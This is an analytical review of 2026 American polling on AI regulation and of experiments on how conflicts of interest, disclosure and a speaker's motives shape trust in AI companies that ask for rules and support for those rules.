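In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

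Some people bring up the need for regulation without being prompted. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions, such as how they felt about AI. Lack of regulation was among the most common worries.

Most pollsters do suggest it, and the alternative they offer greatly affects the results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that paired most policies with a competing one. In that survey, 57% chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but 38% chose the ban when the alternative required the data centers' AI systems to follow safety rules. The table also includes an October question from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

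| Poll (2026) | What people were asked | For stricter control | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Require independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly? | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Navigator Research, October | More regulation of AI or less? | 66% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Compulsory or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | 65% | 22% |
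| Politico, September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% | 31% |

Support is lowest for the pause, the most drastic measure in the table. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A large majority for "regulation" in a poll is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular bill, especially a severe one.

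Many supporters of AI rules may also not feel strongly about them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. But in Navigator's polls, the share who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, though 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

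Chaiken's experiment with students suggested that people rely more on their impression of the speaker when the subject matters less to them. So someone who supports safety standards in a survey but rarely thinks about them might change their mind after hearing that an AI company helped write the bill. None of the questions in the table mentioned a company's support, so the results cannot show how many people would change their minds.

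### Who should be in charge

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust the government to control them. In the USC survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government. Two thirds of respondents to the May CBS poll thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. When the AP-NORC Center asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans.

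Given these doubts, it makes sense that people favor outsiders when polls offer them as a choice. Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. Only 21% included AI companies among their three, the same share as for an international organization. The AI Policy Institute's survey didn't offer an independent body as an option, and respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

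Voters agree more on rejecting self-regulation than on what should replace it. The campaign group Public Citizen lists a 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI. Opponents of a safety bill may therefore persuade more voters by saying that AI companies will control the regulator than by saying that the companies want to be regulated.

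### Pollsters with something to gain

Several of the organizations that publish these polls have a conflict of interest. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but its release for an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quoted an AI Policy Network official saying the results were "why we need AI legislation now". The Future of Life Institute, which signed the September letter asking senators for binding standards, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 adults. Navigator is aligned with the Democrats and publishes messaging advice as well as polls. Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest if it published a poll about rules it had asked for.

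A pollster with a cause can choose questions that are likely to get favorable answers, publish only the good results, or describe the results generously. The AI Policy Institute's June report states in a heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere it puts Republican support at 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies. A journalist in a hurry might repeat the heading without seeing those figures.

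These interests probably do not explain the large majorities for regulation. Quinnipiac and USC, which have no obvious stake in AI rules, found support of 86% and 76%, while Navigator found 66%. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but advocacy is an unlikely explanation for results lower than a university's. The AI Policy Institute also published the full wording of its questions, which makes its numbers easier to check, and gave respondents the main objections to many of its proposals, which probably lowered support.

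Sampling is a separate weakness. The AI Policy Institute recruited people who had signed up for online panels, whereas the AP-NORC Center uses a probability-based panel, in which each household has a known chance of selection. The usual margin of error (4.2 percentage points for the institute's survey) accounts only for chance variation in who gets sampled, not for the possibility that people who volunteer for surveys think differently about technology from people who don't.

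### Two explanations for the same numbers

Distrust of AI companies might cause people to demand rules, as it seems to have done for the signers of the September letter to senators. Or both opinions might come from a general unease about AI or the state of the country. The article on the USC survey calls distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but totals for the whole population cannot establish that.

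Quinnipiac's totals show why, because they fit two different patterns of support. Everyone who distrusts AI leaders could support independent standards, along with at most half of those who trust the leaders. Or everyone who trusts the leaders could support the standards, along with only 81% of those who distrust them. A researcher would need to compare the two groups directly to find out which is closer to the truth.

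Even that comparison would not settle what causes what. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 are uneasy about AI and 40 are not. Suppose that:

- among the uneasy, 90% distrust AI companies and 90% want rules;
- among the rest, 50% distrust the companies and 60% want rules;
- within each group, people who distrust the companies are no more likely to want rules than people who trust them.

In a poll of all 100 people, 74% would say they distrust the companies and 78% would say they want rules. Support for rules would be 82% among those who distrust the companies and 67% among everyone else. Distrust would appear to have raised support by 15 points, even though unease produced the whole difference.

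The poll results would be the same if distrust did cause the 15-point difference. But in that case, support for rules would fall from 78% to about 72% if the companies won the trust of half the people who had distrusted them. If unease were the cause, support would stay at 78% however well the companies behaved, unless their behavior also made people less uneasy.

Polls show signs of general unease. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were concerned about AI. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement. People who give pessimistic answers to one question also tend to give them to others. In Navigator's October survey, 49% of people who felt bad about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt confident. CBS News' *Most Americans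 doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that people with those doubts are especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs.

Unease is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Among people who told Navigator that they love AI, 57% still wanted more regulation.

### Holding other opinions fixed

Researchers can try to separate the explanations by comparing people who trust the companies to different degrees but are alike in other ways. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did this using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced technologies, such as AI smarter than humans and the data centers that could train it, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

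The researchers measured trust in companies by averaging people's answers to three questions: whether they trusted AI companies in general, whether they thought an AI's creators could control it, and whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits. Only the last question was about motive. The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging four answers about the harm AI might do, from personal harm to human extinction.

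Bullock and colleagues then used regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while the rest stay fixed. Their full equation for slowing AI was, in outline:

support for slowing AI = constant + a × trust in government + b × trust in companies + c × trust in AI technology + d × perceived risk + terms for age, sex, politics and so on + error

The equation for bans had the same form. The researchers estimated both equations together because people who support one policy more than its equation predicts tend to do the same for the other. They also ran a version without perceived risk, which changed the estimates. The table gives the estimates of a, b, c and d in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread.

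| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

If two people match on every other variable in the first version of the equation, but one scores 1.8 points (one standard deviation) lower on trust in companies, the equation predicts that the less trusting person's support for slowing AI will be about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. When the two also see the same amount of risk, the predicted difference shrinks to about 0.2 points, and the predicted difference in support for bans disappears.

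People who distrust AI companies want more restrictions, but much of this link overlaps with how dangerous they think AI is. Perceived risk predicts support for restrictions far better than trust in companies does.

In the regression, people who trust government more are keener to restrict AI. But Bullock and colleagues also report simple correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and hold nothing else fixed, and in these, people who said they trusted governments were less keen to slow AI down (−0.28). The sign changes because those people also tend to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI technology (0.62), and people who trust those tend to support restrictions less. Some people are more trusting in general than others, as we would expect if the general-unease explanation were right.

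### Why a single survey cannot decide

The effect of distrust shrinks or vanishes when the regression holds perceived risk fixed. This could be because unease came first and produced both the distrust and the sense of risk, or because distrust makes AI seem dangerous. Someone who thinks a company will cut corners to make money has good reason to expect its products to do more harm. In that case, perceived risk would be a step between distrust and the demand for rules, and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Bullock and colleagues lean towards this second explanation when they suggest that trust in companies may matter most for its effect on risk perception.

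The remaining link between distrust and support for slowing AI is also ambiguous. It could reflect a direct effect of distrust or unease that the four questions about harm didn't capture. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already want rules may come to distrust companies they see resisting those rules. Bullock and colleagues say they cannot test causes with their data and call for experiments. They also acknowledge that their survey's focus on AI's risks may have influenced some answers.

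Repeating a poll is of limited help in showing whether distrust leads people to support rules. Support for more regulation rose by six points in Navigator's surveys between December 2025 and October 2026. During that period, AI executives called for a slowdown, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, and data centers became an issue in major midterm races. Any of these events could have increased distrust, unease and support for rules at the same time. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show which opinion changed first, but a single news story could still change all of them in the same week.

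There is also a gap in what pollsters have asked. A person can strongly distrust AI companies without an AI company's support for a particular rule making them suspicious of that rule. To measure this kind of suspicion, a researcher has to tell some randomly chosen people who is behind a proposal and not tell the others, as the polling firm Verasight did with a question that named a sponsor.

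## Experiments on motives and conflicts of interest

If researchers choose at random who learns about a speaker's motive, general unease will be about equally common among those who learn it and those who don't, so it cannot explain why the two groups answer differently. Researchers have run experiments like this about scientists, food companies, energy companies and climate campaigners. Most found that people trust a speaker less when the motive seems suspect, and several found that people believe the speaker's claims less. Only a few measured support for a policy, which can persist even when trust in the speaker falls.

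### Accusing a scientist of having an interest

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared accusations about a scientist's motives with attacks on the scientist's evidence. In their study, 439 students at five American colleges read scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already hold a firm view. In one, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers.

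Each student read six claims with no attack and six followed by one. A student might learn, for example, that Dr. Martinez had not used a control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. Students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The instructions told them to base their ratings on whether the claim was true, not on what they thought of the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults from an online panel. The table shows how many points each attack moved the average rating towards opposition.

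| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

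Contrary to what Barnes and colleagues had expected, attacks on the evidence did not lower belief more than an accusation of a conflict of interest did. In both groups, the effects of the first four attacks were too similar to tell apart, while the last two may have had no effect. Readers minded possible dishonesty in a researcher much more than possible incompetence. The accusation of a conflict lowered belief by 0.41 standard deviations among the students and 0.58 among the adults, a moderate effect by the usual conventions.

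They probably ended up unsure of the claims rather than convinced of the opposite. One claim averaged 3.03 without an attack, slightly on the favorable side of the scale's 3.5 midpoint, so a shift of about 0.6 would take it just past the midpoint. Uncertainty is roughly the right response to learning that a witness would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

It is harder to say whether readers were right to treat a conflict of interest as seriously as a flawed study. Dr. Martinez's results would show very little without a control group, whereas a well-run study by a paid consultant still provides some evidence. But the readers saw only one sentence about what he had found, so they had to take his word for it.

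Some doctors also react to who paid for a medical study, even though they are better placed to judge it for themselves. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published an experiment with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The trials differed in how rigorous they were, and each summary said that a large drug company had funded the trial, said that the National Institutes of Health (the American government's medical research agency) had, or did not mention funding.

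The doctors could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. Among equally rigorous trials, they found the company-funded ones less credible, and their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high as after a government-funded trial. For example, if 50% of doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after the same trial with company funding.

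The Incidental Economist argues that this reaction could be rational. A reader of a summary cannot see whether the funder held back data, left earlier failed trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than governments, their trials deserve less trust. But nobody knows how much less, and examples of companies behaving badly do not show that other funders behave better.

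Other researchers have found no such effect on professionals. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, those who learned that a company had funded a study of a fictitious drug found the study as credible and relevant as the others did. They were more critical when the study reported a positive result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that such reporting had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

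One possible reason for the difference is that Kesselheim's doctors each saw several funders, and the contrast may have drawn their attention to funding. Barnes and colleagues put the conflict of interest in its own sentence, right after the claim. This explanation would fit the older finding that people consider a persuader's motives mainly when something brings those motives to mind. If so, a line at the bottom of a report disclosing that an AI company paid for it may have little effect on readers.

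### A company among the partners

A company can also reduce trust in the people it works with. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fat in food are harmful. The researchers varied who would carry it out, using every combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning charity. Participants said how far they agreed with seven statements about the partnership, for example that it would hide important findings that did not suit its members. The researchers combined the answers into a fairness score from 1 to 7.

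Adding Kellogg's lowered the fairness score by 0.92 points, and adding the charity raised it by 0.41. Adding the university or the government agency made no reliable difference. Besley and colleagues ran a second experiment with 627 people, about whether new genetically modified grains might be good for health, and adding Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.73 points. They had chosen Kellogg's because students in a preliminary test liked it better than similar companies, so a less popular company might have lowered the score more.

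Participants also said whether they would use the results in choosing their own diet, whether they would share them, and whether the government should pay attention to them. Kellogg's involvement lowered these ratings too, by about 0.6 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second, apparently because it made the research seem less fair. The question about government is the closest the researchers came to asking about policy, but it is a poor measure of policy support, since someone can want the government to ignore a company's study of trans fats and still want trans fats banned.

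Safeguards improved the partnership's fairness ratings only a little. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, a follow-up with 1,263 people, found that including a company lowered the rating by about one point on a similar fairness scale, even when both the university and the charity took part. A promise to keep the partners at arm's length from the university's researchers raised the rating by 0.42 points, and an independent advisory board raised it by 0.28. Publishing all the data raised it by 0.17, which could be due to chance.

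A further 1,076 people read about partnerships with up to three of these safeguards at once. One safeguard raised scores, but a second or third did not raise them further. Scores for a university working with Kellogg's ranged from 4.45 without any safeguard to 5.20 with the highest-scoring combination. A university working with the charity never scored below 5.51.

Procedures may therefore do little to reassure people who object to a company's involvement. However, participants rated only a description of a few sentences, and could not see an advisory board overrule the company or find a mistake in the published data. The experiment shows that people give a safeguard little credit when they first hear of it, but it did not test how they would judge one with a record of working.

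### When admitting a gain helps

Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, tested whether a company can avoid suspicion by talking only about the public good when it promotes carbon capture and storage. With this technology, a power plant or factory traps its carbon dioxide and buries it underground. Environmental groups and energy companies both supported it in the Netherlands at the time.

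Terwel first asked 264 Dutch people about a real environmental group or a real company. Average trust was 5.02 out of 7 for the groups and 4.27 for the companies, although people considered them equally competent. The difference in trust disappeared once Terwel accounted for the motives people attributed to each organization.

Terwel then gave 51 students a report in favor of carbon capture, supposedly written by a group of industrial companies. Some read two environmental arguments, some read two economic ones (such as growth in Dutch exports), and some read one of each.

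| Companies' arguments | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental only | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Economic only | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Students trusted companies that gave only environmental reasons about one point less than the others. They trusted companies that gave both kinds of reason about as much as those that gave only economic ones. In an earlier experiment with 78 students, Terwel found that students also trusted environmental groups more when the groups gave the kind of argument people expected of them, although this effect was of borderline statistical significance. Both experiments had small groups of participants, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

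Gerdien de Vries and colleagues, including Terwel, found a similar pattern in 2015. People were less likely to suspect an energy company of greenwashing (making itself look greener than it is) when it gave an economic reason for a green investment than when it gave an environmental one.

Admitting that it will profit can help a company because a listener who already expects this learns little about the profit but something about the company's honesty. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be frank or evasive. If it expects to profit, a frank company admits it 80% of the time and an evasive one 20%, and no company admits to a profit it does not expect. After hearing the admission, the listener should be 80% confident that the company is frank.

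If the company gives only public-spirited reasons, how frank it seems should depend on how strongly the listener already suspected that it would profit. A listener who was 90% sure of this should now be only 25% confident that the company is frank, because it has probably left something out. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance of profit should still be 47% confident. Admitting a profit motive also has a drawback with this more trusting listener, because it reveals a motive they had thought unlikely.

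Admitting a gain should work best with people who already suspect one. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found something like this in 2003. People reacted worst to a company that claimed purely public-spirited motives when its own gain was obvious, which suggests that they resented the concealment more than the gain. According to van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester's summary of the results in *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, admitting both public-spirited and self-interested motives helped only when the researchers had asked people to think about the company's reasons before judging it. Other people preferred the company that mentioned only the public good.

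Van Prooijen and colleagues found that a company seemed less sincere when it admitted that helping the environment would save it money. They showed 117 Dutch people a web page on which a fictional oil company explained why it was cutting its emissions. Every version gave an environmental reason, and some added that the company would save money, that the law was getting stricter, or both. Participants who read about the savings gave the company a lower average score for sincere concern (3.53 out of 7, against 3.89 for the others). They also agreed more strongly that it was exploiting environmental problems for its own benefit (4.63 against 4.08).

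This result conflicts with Terwel's less than it first appears to, because Terwel asked whether the companies were honest and deserved trust, while van Prooijen and colleagues asked what the company's motives were. Someone who hears a company admit to a profit motive may reasonably conclude that it is both more selfish and more honest than they had thought. The findings still disagree somewhat, since van Prooijen had earlier found that trust in wind power projects depended only on whether a company gave environmental reasons. But wind power is popular, and people may not have been looking for a hidden motive.

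Mentioning the law lowered the oil company's score for sincere concern as much as mentioning money did, but did not make the company seem more selfish. An AI company that says it tests its models because the law requires it might get a similar response. People would give it less credit for good intentions but would have no new reason to think it was exploiting the issue.

The findings suggest that an AI company asking for regulation should admit any benefit it expects when it speaks to suspicious listeners, such as lawmakers who have often heard accusations of regulatory capture. The trust this earns may not last. If evasive companies learn that admissions earn trust, they will make them as often as frank companies do, and listeners will no longer be able to use admissions to judge who is honest. Even a believable admission answers only the charge of concealment, since the rule could still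 favor the company at the public's expense.

### What disclosure does to the adviser

Many professions require people to disclose conflicts of interest, so that listeners can decide how much to discount what they say. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed how disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggest a figure. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more if it was high.

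Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators they advised did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about it discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left estimators worse off and advisers better off.

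Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may raise their estimates to compensate, and advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less obliged to be honest. Both could apply to a company that begins its testimony by admitting that it would profit from a bill. But an AI company has more to lose from exaggerating than a student giving advice about the value of a jar of coins, because rivals, journalists and former employees can contradict the company, and it will have to testify again.

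Each jar had a correct answer, so it is also possible to check whether the estimators discounted by the right amount. They discounted too little. The same check is impossible for Barnes and colleagues' invented claims, which had no correct answers. People may therefore react too weakly to a conflict of interest in one setting and too strongly in another.

In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have seemed to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict or when people could decide in private. It should therefore matter little to voters, who mark their ballots in private, but a legislator questioning a polite chief executive in public might feel it more.

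Disclosing conflicts of interest can also have no effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* reports an experiment at a scientific journal in which reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest made the same recommendations as those who did not. The reviews were real and had consequences for the authors. Most of the reviewers presumably had the whole paper and so had less need to rely on the authors' word, though they could not necessarily detect everything a biased author might do.

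### One message from a stranger

In most of these experiments, participants had never heard of the speaker. They knew only what Dr. Martinez had found and what counted against him. His consulting fee would probably have mattered less if they had followed his career for years. Similarly, people who already have an opinion of Altman, Musk or Amodei may change it little when reminded that these men are rich. But a famous speaker's reputation may also make an accusation easier to believe. Kellogg's is a real and familiar company, and its name alone lowered people's expectations of fairness.

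Participants also heard about the motive once and answered straight away. Besley and colleagues' first experiment took about seven minutes on average. In Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, the advantage of trusted sources had disappeared after four weeks. The effect of an accusation might also fade. But in a political campaign, opponents repeat an accusation for months. A researcher who exposes people to an accusation once cannot tell whether its effect will fade or build up over a campaign, or whether the accusation will become so familiar that people stop noticing it.

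Barnes and colleagues' readers did not hear Dr. Martinez defend himself, and no independent scientist told them that the foot powder result had held up. This may be the most important difference from a real dispute. Independent confirmation would probably have made his consulting fee matter much less, just as independent tests of an AI company's warnings would probably make the company's motives matter less.

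Rival messages can also make trust matter more. Terwel describes how in 1995 the oil company Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in deep water, and judged the environmental risk negligible. The campaign group Greenpeace portrayed the risk as high. Most people could not assess the danger themselves, and the opposition became so strong that Shell had to give up the plan. Without a comparison case, we cannot tell how much of the opposition came from distrust of Shell. But the public could listen to an organization it trusted more, an option the experiments leave out.

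The follow-up to the Kellogg's experiments gives some indirect evidence about the effect of critics. All participants read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier research. Including the company still lowered the partnership's rating by about one point, close to the 0.92 points in the original experiment, which varied only the description of the partners. People may be suspicious of a food company that studies its own ingredients even without hearing from a critic. An AI company that asks for regulation is a less obvious case, because how it would benefit from the rule takes some explaining.

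### From the speaker to the policy

Distrust does not always change people's decisions. Besley and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients who learned about researchers' financial interests were not much less likely to join their clinical trials. People deciding whether to support a law also have reasons unrelated to who proposed it, such as fear of the harm it is meant to prevent.

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that a speaker's conduct can affect support for a policy. In online experiments, Americans read about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy, and some learned that the researcher flew often or used a lot of energy at home. In 2016, the team reported that a large carbon footprint lowered the researcher's credibility and readers' intentions to save energy. In 2019, they reported that it also lowered support for the public policies the researcher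 recommended. A researcher who had since cut their footprint regained much of the lost credibility.

A frequent flyer who asks for higher fuel taxes is, if anything, arguing against their own interest, so a large carbon footprint is not a conflict of interest. A listener who thought only about incentives would believe such a person more. Readers seem to have reasoned instead that someone who really feared climate change would live differently. AI companies are open to the same objection when they warn of a dangerous race while training ever more capable models. Admitting that they profit would not answer it, but slowing down might, as cutting emissions did for the climate researcher.

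Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested how an industry's conduct affects support for regulating it. Their experiments involved American voters, environmental activists and government officials, all of whom can press companies to accept tougher rules. Some participants learned that companies had voluntarily adopted modest measures to protect the environment. This reduced support for stricter government regulation in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry had taken part.

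Critics suspect AI companies of this strategy when the companies sign voluntary commitments or circulate a mild bill. The experiments show that the strategy could work, even on activists who have good reason to be wary of it, but they cannot show that any company has such a motive. Malhotra and colleagues varied the companies' conduct, not people's suspicion of it. Their results still suggest that a public that trusted voluntary commitments would demand less legislation, so doubts about those commitments may help sustain demand for it.

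Terwel also measured acceptance of a policy, the use of carbon capture. An organization's position for or against the technology influenced participants more when they had reason to think the organization competent. The experiment varied competence rather than motive, so it shows only that people sometimes take their view of a complicated policy from whoever is recommending it.

Attari's team found that support for a policy falls when its advocate is discredited, and Malhotra and colleagues found that it also falls when the industry to be regulated behaves well. The two results are compatible because people have reason to doubt a rule if they distrust the person recommending it, but reason to want one if they distrust the industry that would have to obey it.

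An AI company that asks for regulation is both a source of warnings about the danger and a target of the proposed rule, so an attack on its motives could raise or lower support. Much may depend on the accusation. If opponents say that the company exaggerates the danger to impress investors, people have a reason to doubt its warnings, which should weaken the case for a rule. The case could grow stronger if opponents say instead that the company will cut corners for profit, because a company like that needs regulating.

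## Experiments on AI policy: does it matter who delivers the message?

Few researchers have randomly varied who delivers a message about AI or who backs an AI policy. None seems to have told people that a rule would profit the company backing it, or to have compared AI executives with scientists, former employees or officials as advocates of the same rule. The closest experiments varied a politician's name, the body that would write the rule, or the profession of the person reporting the facts. Where researchers also varied the content, the content mattered far more than the source.

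### A senator's name on the bill

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about legislation that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight randomly chose which respondents saw a version of the question that named Senator Bernie Sanders, who had suggested the idea. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and 48%, respectively.

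The 48% shows that many Republicans will support an idea from one of the most left-wing members of the Senate. The 11-point drop measures the effect of his name, but it is uncertain. If about 30% of the respondents were Republicans, the drop is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce. The five-point drop in the whole sample could be due to chance.

Sanders's name is a partisan cue. It suggests to Republicans that the proposal fits the values of someone they usually disagree with, but not that he would profit from it. A company's name is a commercial cue and might work differently. Most Democrats and most Republicans told CBS News that AI companies want power, so a company's backing could reduce support for a rule in both parties. The stock transfer is also a poor stand-in for a safety rule, because a company that endorsed it would be offering to give up half its shares.

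Verasight asked about commercial motives, though not in an experiment, in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Of the respondents, 43% thought AI companies had designed their proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves by steering regulation in favor of established firms, which is close to an accusation of regulatory capture. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure.

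In the same survey, 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 11% were opposed. Even if all the opponents were among the 43% who were suspicious, about three quarters of that group would still have supported the review. But the question did not link the review to any company.

### When companies write the rule

The closest test of corporate involvement comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

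- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- The authors were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rule would apply either nationally or internationally.

This is a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to estimate how much each one matters. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but government-written proposals only about 3 points more often than company-written ones. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same source or the same aim. In pairs that did differ, people must have picked the government's proposal over the companies' about 53% of the time and the safety proposal over the innovation one about 61% of the time.

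If people's preferences about who writes a rule and what it is for simply add up, most would rather have a safety rule written by technology firms than a rule to promote innovation written by the government. People also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and company-written proposals still averaged above the midpoint.

People may distrust companies' motives even though the gap is small. Someone might think that technology firms are greedy but understand AI better than officials do, and these beliefs would partly cancel out. The differences between countries fit this explanation. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authors, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rule-makers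 where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

Americans seem much more hostile to company-written standards when a pollster asks about them directly. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the gap between government-led and company-led standards was 38 points. Respondents had nothing else to weigh against authorship, and the company-led option also let companies judge their own compliance. A political campaign could likewise make a company's role the main issue, and the conjoint result would then understate the damage.

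People also appear to trust an AI company more when it follows rules written by others. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked participants to rate companies based on short descriptions of their practices. Clear explanations of the technology and attention to customers' feedback raised trust most, but following national or international standards also raised trust more than following an internal code. The researchers did not vary how much a company stood to gain or measure support for any law.

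### Scientists and journalists

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and the messenger. Their 2,142 American participants read one of four short texts or, in a control group, nothing. Two texts explained how AI could reduce energy use in buildings. The other two warned that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, giving the example that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, the wording was almost identical, but one text cited a scientist's work and the other cited a news article.

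Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to +100. The control group averaged about 42. The warning raised support by 5.4 points, and the favorable text lowered it by 4.2, though that drop could be chance. Even the 5.4-point rise is borderline, because it passes the one-sided test the researchers used after predicting the direction but would narrowly fail the more common two-sided test. The texts changed beliefs about AI's environmental impact much more, by 20 to 30 points on a similar scale.

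The messenger detectably affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. The warning raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and by roughly 3 points when it came from the news, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

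These results provide little evidence about suspicion, because neither a scientist nor a reporter has an obvious financial stake in regulating AI companies' energy use. Changing a few words of attribution is also a weak treatment. People do claim to care about the source. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents named university and non-profit researchers among those they trusted for guidance on AI safety, while one in five trusted nobody. Those who knew least about AI were more likely to rely on the companies.

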